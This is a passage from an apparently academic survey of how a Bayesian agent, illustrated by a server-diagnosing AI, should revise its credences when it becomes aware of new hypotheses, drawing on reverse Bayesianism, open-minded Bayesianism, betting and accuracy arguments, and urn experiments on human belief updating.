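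The default fails if the new idea changes how well an old hypothesis predicts the data. Suppose the server recovered by itself after its last failure, and the agent had treated this as irrelevant. It then thinks to distinguish intermittent faults from permanent ones. If only intermittent faults allow a recovery, and 20% of disk faults but 60% of memory faults are intermittent, the agent should multiply its 2/3 credence in a disk fault by 0.2 and its 1/3 credence in a memory fault by 0.6. After rescaling, these credences become 0.4 and 0.6. One can read the party example the same way, since the party makes your partner's visit much less surprising if she and your best friend are just warm friends.

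An agent that keeps its data can handle such cases by applying the ratio rule to its original priors and then recalculating with the new likelihoods. This also weakens Steele and Stefánsson's objection to a separate second step, because the step isn't spontaneous if the agent is reassessing recorded data it had misread.

The agent also should not apply the rule to symptoms or predictions. Suppose it thinks the next failure is equally likely to come at peak load or at a quiet time, whether the disk or the memory is at fault. A power fault would make peak load 90% likely. If the agent gives a power fault credence 1/4, the probability that the next failure comes at peak load becomes 3/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.6. The ratio of peak to quiet goes from 1:1 to 3:2, while the ratio of disk to memory can stay at 2:1.

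The hardest cases are those where the priors came from a classification that turned out to be incomplete, as with the coin, Jan's politics and the repair log with its "other" column. To handle them, the agent needs to know why it held its old credences. If it stored only the numbers, it can't tell whether its situation is like the singer's or the coin's, and two to one is then no better supported than the alternatives.

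## How much credence should the new possibility get?

Suppose the diagnostic agent still considers the disk fault twice as likely as the memory fault. It can give the power fault a credence of 1%, leaving 66% for the disk and 33% for the memory, or 50%, leaving about 33% and 17%. Reverse Bayesianism allows both, because it fixes only the ratio between the old credences. Karni and Vierø concede that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the new events.

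The choice of starting credence matters most when data are scarce. As before, suppose a load peak causes a restart with probability 0.02 if the disk is at fault, 0.04 if the memory is, and 0.64 if the power supply is. One restart then raises a 1% starting credence in the power fault to 20%, and a 50% starting credence to 96%. After three restarts in a row, both credences are at least 99%. A rough starting figure is therefore good enough if the agent can wait for more data, but not if it must choose a repair after a single restart.

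### Equal shares, simplicity and reserves

The agent could give the new possibility an equal share of its credence. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, note that an agent with N equally probable hypotheses could give a new one 1/(N + 1). The power fault would then get 1/3, and the old faults would share the rest two to one, with 4/9 for the disk and 2/9 for the memory. But, as with Jan's politics, the result depends on how the possibilities are split. If the agent listed three kinds of power fault separately, they would get 3/5 in total.

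A prior that favors simple hypotheses is less sensitive to splitting. Under Solomonoff's universal prior, the power fault in the earlier example had 1/32 of the disk fault's credence, so the power fault's share here would be about 2% after rescaling. To use this prior, the agent needs a programming language and some way to estimate program lengths in it.

The agent could also give the new hypothesis some of the credence it has held in reserve for "something else". The philosopher John Earman described this reserve as a "well" from which new theories draw their probability, leaving the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. He worried that later theories would get less and less. If each new theory takes half of what remains in a reserve of 0.1, the first gets 0.05 and the fifth about 0.003. A record of past failures can help the agent decide how large the reserve should be, but not how much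 of it a particular hypothesis deserves.

### Assuming that actions are independent

In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies the outcome of every available action. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds the assumption, called *act independence*, that the outcomes of different actions are statistically independent, so learning how one action would turn out doesn't help the agent predict how the others would.

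Suppose a country can import liquefied natural gas and expects that importing would be safe with probability 0.9 and harmful with probability 0.1. It then learns of fracking, a new way to extract gas, and estimates that fracking would be harmful with probability 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the probabilities for importing at 0.9 and 0.1 but doesn't determine how to split each one between safe and harmful fracking. Act independence splits both four to one in favor of safe fracking.

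| | Fracking is safe | Fracking is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Importing is safe | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Importing is harmful | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The assumption can also determine the total probability of the states that include a newly discovered outcome. Suppose the country discovers a kind of damage it had never considered, and fracking has a 0.2 chance of causing it and importing a 0.1 chance. The states that include this damage then have a total probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The probabilities of the old states keep their ratios and now sum to 0.72.

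Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the actions. Chakravarty and colleagues think it likely that groundwater contamination from fracking is independent of fires from imported gas. By contrast, the risk of catching HIV from shared needles is related to the risk from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. In such cases the agent also needs the correlation ρ between the outcomes. In the table, the probability that both options are harmful would become

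0.2 × 0.1 + ρ × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.12ρ

With ρ = 0.5 this is 0.08, four times the figure for independent actions.

This approach offers the diagnostic agent little help. If only one part has failed, replacing the disk works only when replacing the memory would not, so the outcomes of its repairs are far from independent. Chakravarty and colleagues also assume that the agent learns the chance of each new outcome when it makes the discovery, but an agent that has just thought of a power fault usually hasn't learned how likely one is.

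### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn developed *open-minded Bayesianism* to let an agent add a hypothesis partway through an investigation and still use the data it already has. In their main example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for *Salmonella*. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of five positives is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for a careless one. If she began with equal credence in each, she is now more than 99.9999% sure the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

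The *vocal* version gives the catch-all a prior τ but leaves its value unspecified. Let T be the set of explicit hypotheses, and let x(E) be the catch-all's likelihood, which is also unspecified. For each explicit hypothesis H,

P(H) = (1 − τ) × P(H | T)

P(H | E) = (1 − τ) × P(H | T) × P(E | H) / [(1 − τ) × P(E | T) + τ × x(E)]

The inspector can't calculate her credence in a careless kitchen from this. With τ = 0.1, that credence would be about 0.003 if x(E) were 0.5 and over 0.999 if x(E) were one in a million. But the unknowns cancel when she compares two explicit hypotheses, so she still knows a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as likely as a careful one. When she thinks of the strips, she splits the catch-all's prior into a definite value p for the new hypothesis and an unspecified remainder τ′.

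The *silent* version drops these symbols and makes every credence conditional on the explicit hypotheses. The inspector directly chooses her current credence p in contaminated strips and multiplies each old credence by 1 − p. She could choose 1/2 or 1/1,000, and the five positive tests need not affect her choice. Wenmackers and Romeijn consider this too much freedom.

In the *retroactive* variant, she instead chooses the credence p₀ that the new hypothesis N would have had before the tests, and then conditionalizes on them:

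P(N | E) = p₀ × P(E | N) / [p₀ × P(E | N) + (1 − p₀) × P(E | T)]

With equal priors of 1/3, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen, and her credence in contamination is 0.9997. A prior of 1/3 is too high if strips are rarely contaminated, but even with a prior of 1 in 1,000, her credence in contamination would be 0.86.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) points out that the retroactive variant doesn't restrict the agent, because every final credence corresponds to some prior. For example, choosing 1/2 directly in the silent version amounts to a prior of about 1 in 6,250. The retroactive calculation is still useful because the inspector may know how often strips are contaminated, but she can't directly judge what her credence should be after five positive tests.

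The *hybrid* version, which Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer, is silent until a new hypothesis arrives. The agent then takes p from the catch-all, as in the vocal version, and uses

p₀ = p / (1 − τ′)

in the retroactive formula. Suppose the inspector has a reserve of 0.1 and takes 0.04 for the strips, which leaves 0.06. Then p₀ is 0.04/0.94 ≈ 0.043, and the five tests raise it to 0.996.

This calculation gives the reserve a definite size, as Sterkenburg and de Heide do. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the size indefinite, and they use this to answer Earman's worry, since a reserve of no particular size can't be shown to be running out. Sterkenburg and de Heide reply that it is then unclear whether the reserve limits a new hypothesis's credence at all. Their reply seems right, because an indefinite reserve makes room for new hypotheses without determining how much credence they should get.

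All these versions have another drawback, which Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. The inspector learns only what to believe if the truth is among her explicit hypotheses. To decide whether to close the restaurant, she also needs to know how likely that condition is to hold, and neither the silent nor the vocal version gives her a number for it.

### Can old data support a new hypothesis?

The retroactive and hybrid versions let the five tests support a hypothesis that the inspector invented to explain them. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble explaining how this is possible, a difficulty known as the *problem of old evidence*. Once an agent is certain of some data E, P(E) is 1, so conditionalizing on E again leaves every credence unchanged.

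His examples include the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly over time, and by the late nineteenth century astronomers knew it shifts faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general relativity, published in 1915, explained the difference. Physicists regarded this as strong support for the theory, although they had known about the shift for decades.

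Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that old data should count fully as evidence. In his view, likelihoods describe what each theory predicts, whether or not anyone already knows the result, so old data multiply the odds on the new theory by the ratio of the two theories' likelihoods.

Astronomers had measured the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, and Einstein's theory predicted 43. The measurement was therefore to be expected under general relativity and extremely improbable under the older theory. Because this likelihood ratio was so large, general relativity needed only a non-negligible prior to end up probable, and Howson thinks its simplicity and unity justified one.

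The philosopher Daniel Garber had given a different answer in 1983. He held that general relativity gained support from the discovery, new in 1915, that it *implies* the shift. Howson objects that physicists, including Einstein, took the shift itself as the evidence. He also finds it bizarre that a purely mathematical fact should confirm a theory about planets. Wenmackers and Romeijn are more sympathetic to Garber's approach, but they point out that it requires the agent to have the new theory in its hypothesis space already. An agent that has stored its data would do much the same calculation on either view. It would work out what the new hypothesis predicts and compare that with the record.

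But full credit can be abused. Demski, in *Problem of Old Evidence*, imagines a "Dr. Bad" whose theory of gravity is just a list of the observed positions of the planets. It fits the old data at least as well as Einstein's theory. In a similar example from Howson, someone tosses a coin 100 times, then proposes that the coin was certain to show the observed number of heads and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis gives the result probability 1, while a fair coin gives any exact number of heads a probability of at most 0.08. Only a low prior can keep the hypothesis from ending up more probable than the fair coin.

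A simplicity prior supplies the low prior automatically. Rathmanner and Hutter would give every new hypothesis its universal prior and then conditionalize on all the old data. Each bit of data that Dr. Bad copies into his theory makes its program one bit longer. The extra bit halves the prior and at best doubles the likelihood compared with predicting that bit by coin toss, so he gains nothing by copying.

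Demski describes two cases in which this protection fails. In the first, a supposed new law of prime numbers secretly contains a standard method for calculating primes. That method is a short program, so the prior hardly penalizes the cheat. In the second, a forecasting site gives points for old questions. Newcomers could claim that they would have answered them all correctly, and nobody could measure how complex the newcomers are. The diagnostic agent would have the same difficulty with a hypothesis from an outside adviser who had already read the agent's logs.

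### No credit, or some

One way to prevent this abuse is to give old data no weight for new hypotheses. The usual argument is that the agent would otherwise count the data twice, because the data prompted the hypothesis and probably influenced its prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide propose a *forward-looking* version of open-minded Bayesianism that works this way. It is like the hybrid version, except that the agent sets the new hypothesis's likelihood on past data equal to the probability the agent had given those data. The hypothesis's posterior therefore equals its prior. This protects the agent from a stream of hypotheses that fit old data closely but predict badly.

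With this protection, the inspector's credence in contaminated strips stays at 0.043 after the five positive tests, and she would need three more positive dishes to raise it to 0.85. Wenmackers and Romeijn think it reasonable for her to accept the new explanation without ordering more dishes. That seems right here, because "every test is positive" is about as simple as a hypothesis can be, and she didn't need to adjust it to fit her results.

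*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) shows why the credit should depend on how someone arrived at the hypothesis. Its example closely follows a real murder case in California. The defendant says he only witnessed the killing and that the killer was Samoan. About 1% of the local population is Samoan. A DNA profile from the scene matches neither the defendant nor the victim, and it is about 300 times as probable if it came from a Samoan as if it came from someone of another background. The paper's model puts the probability of his guilt at 36% if he told his story before he knew about the DNA report, and at over 90% if he already knew.

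The difference comes from how likely a guilty man would be to tell this story. Mortera and Thompson put that at 5% if he hadn't heard about the report and treat it as certain if he had. The order doesn't matter for other evidence, such as a police officer's report that the defendant was running from the park. They expect it to matter when someone may have shaped the theory to fit the data, as when researchers search a health survey for any association and then theorize that kumquats aid digestion. Data collected after a theory appears may also be weaker evidence if the people collecting them know what they hope to find.

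In simple cases the agent can calculate the discount. Suppose the agent saw the earlier record of 16 restarts in 25 load peaks and chose the power fault's 64% restart rate to match it. At that rate, the record has a probability of about 8.0 × 10⁻⁸. A fairer hypothesis is that a power fault causes restarts at some fixed rate, with every rate equally likely in advance. Averaging over all the rates gives a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, so choosing the rate afterwards inflated the likelihood about fourfold.

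Statisticians call this average the *marginal likelihood*. *Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) explains that it favors models with fewer adjustable parameters. A standard approximation divides the best-fitting likelihood by √n for each parameter, where n is the number of observations. Here that gives a factor of 5, close to the exact figure of about 4. Even after this reduction, the memory fault remains the worse explanation, because under it the record has a probability of only 3 × 10⁻²³.

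This kind of partial credit seems best when the agent knows which features of a hypothesis came from the data. It gives general relativity and the contaminated strips nearly full credit and Dr. Bad almost none. If the agent can't tell how a hypothesis came about, the forward-looking rule is safer, though slower.

### What the agent needs to know

The methods differ in what they require the agent to know or to have stored.

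| Method | What the agent has to supply |
|---|---|
| Equal division | A list of possibilities and a reason to divide it that way |
| Simplicity prior | A programming language and an estimate of each hypothesis's length |
| Share of a reserve | The size of the reserve and the fraction the newcomer takes |
| Act independence | The chance of each new outcome and a reason to think the actions are unrelated |
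| Silent version | A credence in the newcomer that already takes the data into account |
| Retroactive variant | A prior for the newcomer, the old data and the newcomer's likelihood on them |
| Hybrid version | The same, plus a reserve of definite size |
| Forward-looking version | A share of a definite reserve, but no likelihood on old data |

The silent version needs no stored data, but the agent has to weigh all the evidence informally. In the retroactive and hybrid versions, the agent has the easier task of choosing a prior, and it can often use a base rate. If a repair company knows that 5% of failed servers have a bad power supply, the diagnostic agent can use 5% as the prior and then update on the evidence in its log. But an agent that has kept only its current credences can't do this calculation.

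Without a base rate, the agent can calculate how much starting credence the power fault would need to change its decision. After one restart, a power fault is more likely than not if its starting credence was above 4%. After three restarts in a row, a starting credence of about 1 in 10,000 is enough. The agent may have no idea whether the right figure is 1% or 50%, but after three restarts either one would lead it to check the power supply.

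## Do betting and accuracy arguments single out one rule?

So far, the arguments for and against each rule have rested on examples and on axioms that a critic can reject. Bayesians can defend conditionalization more strongly by proving that an agent that departs from it will lose money or hold less accurate beliefs. Such proofs might also settle what the diagnostic agent should believe once it thinks of the power fault, but when Pettigrew extends six of them to awareness growth, he finds that they no longer all support the same conclusion.

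### Losing money and losing accuracy

The diagnostic agent starts with credence 2/3 in a disk fault and is about to scan for corrupted files, which it expects to find with probability 0.5. If it finds them, conditionalization raises its credence in a disk fault to 0.8. Suppose it plans to stop at 0.6 instead. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three trades, each of which the agent considers fair at the time:

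1. Before the scan, the agent pays £80 for a bet that returns £100 if the disk is at fault. If the scan finds no corrupted files, the bookmaker refunds the £80.
2. Also before the scan, the agent bets £10 at even odds that it will find corrupted files.
3. If it finds them, it sells the first bet back for £60.

If the files are corrupted, the agent loses £20 on the disk and wins £10 on the scan. If they aren't, it gets its refund and loses £10 on the scan. It ends up £10 poorer either way, so the bets form a Dutch book. Nobody can construct one against an agent that plans to conditionalize.

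Other betting arguments establish only an expected loss. Suppose someone offers the agent the £100 bet for £70 after a positive scan. The agent refuses because its credence is now 0.6, although the bet is worth £80 given that scan, according to its original credences.

Accuracy arguments judge credences by their closeness to the truth instead of by the money they would win or lose. A common measure gives each credence a penalty equal to the square of its distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. After a positive scan, the agent's original credences imply an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for a credence of 0.8, and 0.20 for a credence of 0.6. This measure is *strictly proper*, which means that an agent with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any alternative set.

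Applied to awareness growth, the six arguments lead to three different norms. *Anything Goes* puts no limits on the new credences. The *Weak Reflection Principle* requires the old credences to be a weighted average of the new ones the agent might adopt. *Conservatism* requires the agent to keep every old credence. Each row of the table covers a betting argument and an accuracy argument.

| Basis of the argument | Norm for refinement | Norm for expansion |
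|---|---|---|
| Expected results of an updating plan | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| Guaranteed losses from combining the old credences with a plan | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Expected results of the new credences themselves | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

### Planning for an idea you haven't had

Four of the six arguments concern plans. Before a scan, an agent can plan how it will respond to each possible result, but it can't plan how it will respond to first thinking of a power fault, because making that plan would already expand its awareness to include power faults.

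Pettigrew offers two answers. One is to treat a plan as a disposition. A program that gives every new hypothesis a tenth of its credence is disposed to give the power fault 1/10, even if it has never considered one. The other is to treat a plan as a way to judge the agent from outside. An evaluator asks whether the credences the agent actually adopted could have come from a plan that would have been rational to adopt, had the agent been able to adopt it. The first answer seems better for software, since an engineer can inspect and test the disposition.

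However, neither answer saves Peter M. Brown's 1976 argument. Brown proved that, by the agent's own prior, a plan to conditionalize has the highest expected payoff in any later decision. To calculate that payoff, the agent must know what it would learn in each possibility. "Disk fault with corrupted files" determines what the scan will show, but none of the old possibilities determines whether the agent will think of power faults, so the plan's expected payoff is undefined. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's 2006 accuracy version has the same gap, so both arguments support only Anything Goes.

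Someone could fill the gap for the agent by extending its prior to cover the ways its awareness might grow. Mathematically, the agent would then be like someone certain to learn only a trivial truth, and Brown's proof would require it to keep all its old credences. Pettigrew replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that the new credences may be evaluated only by credences that agree with the old ones. The server example supports him, because any extension that keeps 2/3 for the disk and 1/3 for the memory has already given the power fault credence 0.

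### Balancing one change against another

The next pair of arguments gets further. Let P be the agent's old credences and P₁, …, Pₙ the credences it might adopt after the different ways its awareness could grow. The Weak Reflection Principle requires weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that for every old statement X

P(X) = λ₁P₁(X) + … + λₙPₙ(X)

Suppose you give credence 1/2 to Jan being on the left, but would lower it to 5/12 whichever new political distinction you noticed. A bookmaker could charge you £6 now for a bet that pays £12 if Jan is on the left, then buy it back for £5 after you lower your credence, leaving you £1 worse off whatever Jan's politics. Pettigrew adapts an argument by David Lewis that uses sure losses like this one. In the accuracy version, if an agent violates the principle, some other pair of earlier and later credences would have been more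 accurate in total, whatever the truth about Jan.

The principle allows some strange plans. In Pettigrew's example, you might later divide the left into socialists and communists, or the right into social and fiscal conservatives, and you plan how you would respond to each division.

| | Jan is on the left | Jan is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After dividing the left | 3/12 + 2/12 = 5/12 | 7/12 |
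| After dividing the right | 7/12 | 2/12 + 3/12 = 5/12 |

With equal weights, the average of 5/12 and 7/12 is 1/2, so the plan satisfies the principle. A bookmaker can't be sure of a profit without knowing which distinction you will notice. But the difference between socialists and communists is no reason to think Jan is less likely to be on the left. The plan satisfies the principle only because an equally unmotivated response to the other distinction cancels out this one.

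If plans are only a way to judge the agent from outside, the principle rules out nothing. If the agent's probability for a claim dropped from 1/2 to 1/10, an evaluator could still find a plan that fits by supposing that the probability would have risen to 9/10 after an idea the agent never had.

### Where keeping every credence goes too far

The last two arguments evaluate the new credences directly. Dmitri Gallow's accuracy argument (2019) starts from the premise that an agent should stop caring how accurate it would be in possibilities its evidence has ruled out. If the agent uses its prior to find the credences with the best expected accuracy in the remaining possibilities, it arrives at conditionalization. The betting version replaces accuracy with payoff.

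A refinement rules nothing out, so the measure of accuracy stays the same. Because that measure is strictly proper, the old credences still have the highest expected accuracy when the agent calculates it from those credences, so the agent should keep them. If "liberal" had 1/3, the credences in its two new varieties must add up to 1/3. Pettigrew thinks this conclusion is too strong, since he considers it reasonable to give each of Jan's four possible positions 1/4, which would raise "liberal" to 1/2.

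An expansion breaks the calculation because the agent has just learned that its old possibilities didn't cover everything, so it can't average over them to get an expected accuracy. If it kept every old credence, its credence in the power fault would have to stay at 0. Pettigrew uses bets to show another problem with keeping the old credences. Suppose someone gives credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. They will pay £1 for each of three bets, one per position, that return £3 if Jan holds that position. Once "leftist" is on the list, they can see that the three bets together can never make money and will lose £3 if Jan is a leftist. This is a weaker criticism than a sure loss, but it is a reason to change the credences.

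Lowering the old credences can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose the diagnostic agent pays £3 for a pair of bets that together return £3 if the fault is in the disk or the memory. Later it thinks of the power fault, gives it a credence of 1/4, and sells the pair for £2.25. If the agent was certain to think of some new rival and give it a quarter of its credence, the £0.75 loss was certain from the start. This combination violates the Weak Reflection Principle, because "disk or memory" had credence 1 and no average of smaller numbers equals 1. The mistake seems to lie more in the original credences, which left nothing for unknown faults, than in the later change.

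If De Canson is right that all awareness growth is refinement, every case falls under the refinement column of the table, and Gallow's argument supports Conservatism throughout. An agent with 0.6 on the disk, 0.3 on the memory and 0.1 on "something else" would then have to take the power fault's credence entirely from the 0.1 on "something else", however plausible the new idea was.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much credence the newcomer should get. Pettigrew applies Gallow's method only to the old statements, and Carr, in *Epistemic Expansions*, explains why comparing sets of credences of different sizes is hard:

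- If the agent adds up its penalties, every new statement it is uncertain about makes it worse off. It would do best to have opinions only about things that are certain.
- If it averages them, a fairly good new belief can still lower its score. Credence 0.8 in one truth has a penalty of 0.04, but adding credence 0.6 in another truth raises the average to 0.10.
- If it adds up rewards for accuracy instead, almost any new belief counts as an improvement, even when the new credences contradict one another.

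Carr finds the last option the least counterintuitive of the three but doesn't settle on it. Until someone settles on a measure, the agent can't use accuracy to judge whether adding the power fault was an improvement.

### When the old credences lose their authority

All these arguments use the old credences to judge the new ones, and Pettigrew asks why the old ones should have that authority. He assumes that the same evidence can permit several priors, so the agent's own prior has no special claim to be correct. It has authority only because the agent still sees the world through it. A new possibility can make people step back from their beliefs, as a serious illness or bereavement can. For example, someone who hears for the first time that the world might have been created five minutes ago, complete with false memories, may stop trusting everything they believed about the past.

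A new possibility usually calls only some of your credences into question. Discovering that Jan might be a leftist can unsettle your credences about Jan's politics, but it gives you no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left. Pettigrew suggests that credences tend to lose their authority when you realize that you would have started with different ones had you known of the new possibility. You are then free to choose a new prior over the larger space and condition it on all your evidence. He means this as a description of what happens to people, and denies that any norm determines when credences should lose their authority.

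One objection is that this permits an agent to change its mind for no reason. Suppose its credence in a disk fault goes from 0.4 to 0.6 without any new evidence or ideas. The squared penalties for the two credences add up to 0.52 whether or not the disk is at fault. If it had held 0.5 both times, the total would have been 0.50. Pettigrew answers that by the later time the agent can no longer choose 0.5 for both. It can only stay at 0.4 or move, and staying is better only if the disk turns out not to be at fault.

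That answer works for a person partway through life. But the designer of an AI is choosing from the outset, and Pettigrew grants that it would be irrational to choose such a sequence of credences then. The designer also can't leave it to psychology to determine when a prior loses its authority, because the program needs some condition for discarding one. The program can use "Would I have started differently?" as that condition if it has recorded how it set its prior.

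### Deferring to a more aware self

Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth constrains an agent much less than evidence does, a view he notes is close to Steele and Stefánsson's. Their *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* argues that there is no general notion of a conservative change here, because growing awareness blurs the boundary between old and new commitments. Romanovskiy's *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (2022) agrees that every rule has exceptions but rejects the pessimistic conclusion, and keeps reverse Bayesianism as one part of a general procedure for revising credences.

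Other work constrains what the agent expects before its awareness grows. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, consider an agent that expects to have new ideas and represents them with a catch-all. They propose that the agent's value for an outcome, given that it will later hold some better-informed value, should equal that later value. Suppose an unfamiliar repair may have an effect the agent can't yet describe. If the agent thinks it will come to value that effect at 4 with probability 0.75 and at −8 with probability 0.25, it should value it at 1 now. (This simple average assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't expect its probabilities to change.) Steele and Stefánsson derive this principle from a more general one, which they defend by showing that it protects an agent from sure losses over a series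 of choices. They admit that the derived principle may rarely apply, since the agent needs opinions about its future values and must expect no other change that would make its future self less reliable.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) assumes a similar principle and works out its consequences. Suppose an option is worth 5, and the agent expects to find that it comes in two equally likely versions, one worth 8 and the other 2. The average is still 5, but the agent can then choose the better version, so it gains by thinking further before it acts, provided that the effort of thinking doesn't outweigh the gain. The model is looser than Conservatism because a refinement may change the original option's probability, as long as the expected change is zero. Like Weak Reflection, this condition places little constraint on how the agent responds to the particular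 idea it discovers.

### Letting the evidence decide

*Impermissivists*, the Bayesians who think evidence alone fixes the right credences, need no rule connecting old credences to new ones. Some think the right credences are objective "evidential probabilities", while others choose the credences with the highest entropy.

In *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology*, Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024) work through an example of the entropy method. Anne assigns a probability of 0.15 to rain overnight. Her lawn is wet with probability 0.99 if it rained and 0.05 if it didn't. She finds it wet, which raises her credence in rain to about 0.78. Then she learns that her neighbor has a sprinkler, which had a 1% chance of running and would wet the lawn with probability 0.8.

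Anne finds the highest-entropy prior over rain, sprinkler and lawn that fits all these figures, then conditionalizes on the wet lawn. Her credence in rain is still 0.78, because the figures still include the 5% chance of a wet lawn without rain, and the sprinkler accounts for part of that chance. If the neighbor tells her the sprinkler did run, her credence in rain falls to 0.19. Someone who had known about the sprinkler all along would reach the same credences.

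This independence of order is attractive, but it relies on Anne being right to keep the 5%. If she estimated it by thinking only of dew and leaking hoses, learning about the sprinkler should raise it. The method gives a definite answer once she has decided which of her old figures to trust, and reverse Bayesianism left much the same decision open.

As with equal shares, the answer depends on how the agent describes the possibilities. *Measure Selection* (2013) calls this *representation dependence*. An agent that knows nothing about a statement A gives it probability 0.5. If it then learns to express A as "A₁ or A₂" and has no information about either part, three of the four combinations of true and false make A true, so A gets 0.75. An agent whose awareness grows often changes its language in this way, so the impermissivist also has to explain which language is right.

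## Do people and language models revise their beliefs this way?

Betting and accuracy arguments leave an agent with several permissible rules, so it helps to look at what existing reasoners do. Economists have tested experimentally whether people keep the ratios between their old credences when something unforeseen happens, as reverse Bayesianism requires. In simple settings, people did so on average. They are worse at judging how much credence to keep for possibilities nobody has mentioned, which the rule doesn't cover. Researchers know less about how language models behave.

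### Adding balls to an urn

It is hard to surprise people in a laboratory without lying to them. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) tests reverse Bayesianism with urns whose contents can change. The first experiment, described by Becker and colleagues in a 2022 working paper, had 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe.

1. Participants watched 20 draws from an urn of balls marked with prizes. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but nobody told them the numbers.
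2. They estimated the probability of each prize. Their estimates did not have to add up to 100%.
3. The experimenters brought out a second urn, showed one ball from it (worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others) and emptied it into the first. It held 15 balls, and again nobody told participants the number.
4. Participants estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

A surprise that affects people's pay can amount to deception if the experimenters have implied that nothing will change. Becker and colleagues therefore ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they told participants that the urn contained "two and only two prizes" without warning them that balls might be added, but the new balls could not affect the payment for their first valuation of the urn. In the other, they warned participants that new balls might arrive at any point, and these could affect that payment.

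To reward honest estimates, a computer picked a random number between 0 and 1. If a participant's estimate was higher than that number, their chance of winning the prize was the urn's actual probability. Otherwise, their chance was the random number. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 therefore gains nothing by reporting 0.4. If the computer picks 0.5, the false report replaces a 0.6 chance with a 0.5 chance.

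The new balls lowered the true probabilities of the old prizes from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48. Participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts, averaging 0.08 to 0.10 for the smaller prize and 0.11 to 0.14 for the larger one. In each of the four groups, the ratio between the two estimates changed by an average of 0.04 or less. A Bayesian test favored "no change" over "some change" by factors of 6.6 to 16. However, a second test found a small, systematic shift in the group that had been warned and then saw the high prize, where 61 people moved their ratio one way, 29 moved it the other way and 10 kept it the same.

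Individuals followed the rule much less exactly than the averages suggest. Only 68 of the 343 people in this comparison kept the same ratio. Most of the others changed it slightly, and the increases and decreases largely canceled out. Scores on a reasoning test did not predict who came closest to following the rule.

Participants could also see the right answer fairly easily, because they watched the experimenters add new balls without touching the old ones. The experiment resembles Mahtani's case of the singer in the shower, where the ratio should stay the same, but it didn't test a case like her coin, where the ratio should change. The result is good evidence that people roughly follow the rule when it clearly applies.

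Few participants left any probability for unknown prizes. Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 gave estimates that added up to exactly 100%, including 182 of the 193 who had received the warning. Even after the surprise, 158 of these 193 left no probability for other new prizes, although the experimenters had told them only that the prize shown was *one* of the new ones.

Yet before the surprise, the people with the warning valued their chance at a prize more highly. The lowest price they would accept for it averaged about 136 tokens, compared with 110 for the others. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, which in Karni and Vierø's model would mean a high utility for the unknown outcome, but they caution that people often ask higher selling prices for more uncertain prospects. Either way, a person who gave unknown prizes a probability of 0 would have no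 reason to hope for one, so the participants' stated estimates may not capture everything they had in mind.

### Asking about colors nobody has seen

In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles, one at a time and with replacement, from each of four virtual urns. They knew only that each urn held 100 marbles. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each color they had seen and, when asked directly, how many there were of colors they had not seen yet.

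The ratios again held on average. None of the nine comparisons before and after a new color appeared showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests, though the data in two of them were inconclusive. More people kept their ratios exactly this time, partly because a button let them re-enter their previous estimates. In the second urn, for example, 75 of 169 people kept the ratio between the first two colors when a third appeared, and 46 of these had not changed either estimate.

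Those 46 people had presumably taken the new color's share from their estimate for unseen colors. De Canson would regard this as the normal way to handle a new possibility. Most participants took the share partly from the old colors and partly from unseen colors. On average, estimates for the old colors fell by 2 to 7 marbles, and the estimate for unseen colors also fell in most cases.

After each new color, people expected fewer new colors to follow. An earlier version of the paper by Becker and colleagues reports a significant drop in eight of nine comparisons. Pitman and Zabell's rule can give the opposite answer, because it treats a discovery as evidence that more kinds exist. The participants' response seems reasonable for an urn with a few colors. However, they did not apply what they learned from one urn to the next. People who had found four colors in the first urn did not expect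 more new colors in later urns than people who had found two. About a third of participants still expected an unseen color after 30 draws, so people can leave some credence for unseen possibilities when asked to.

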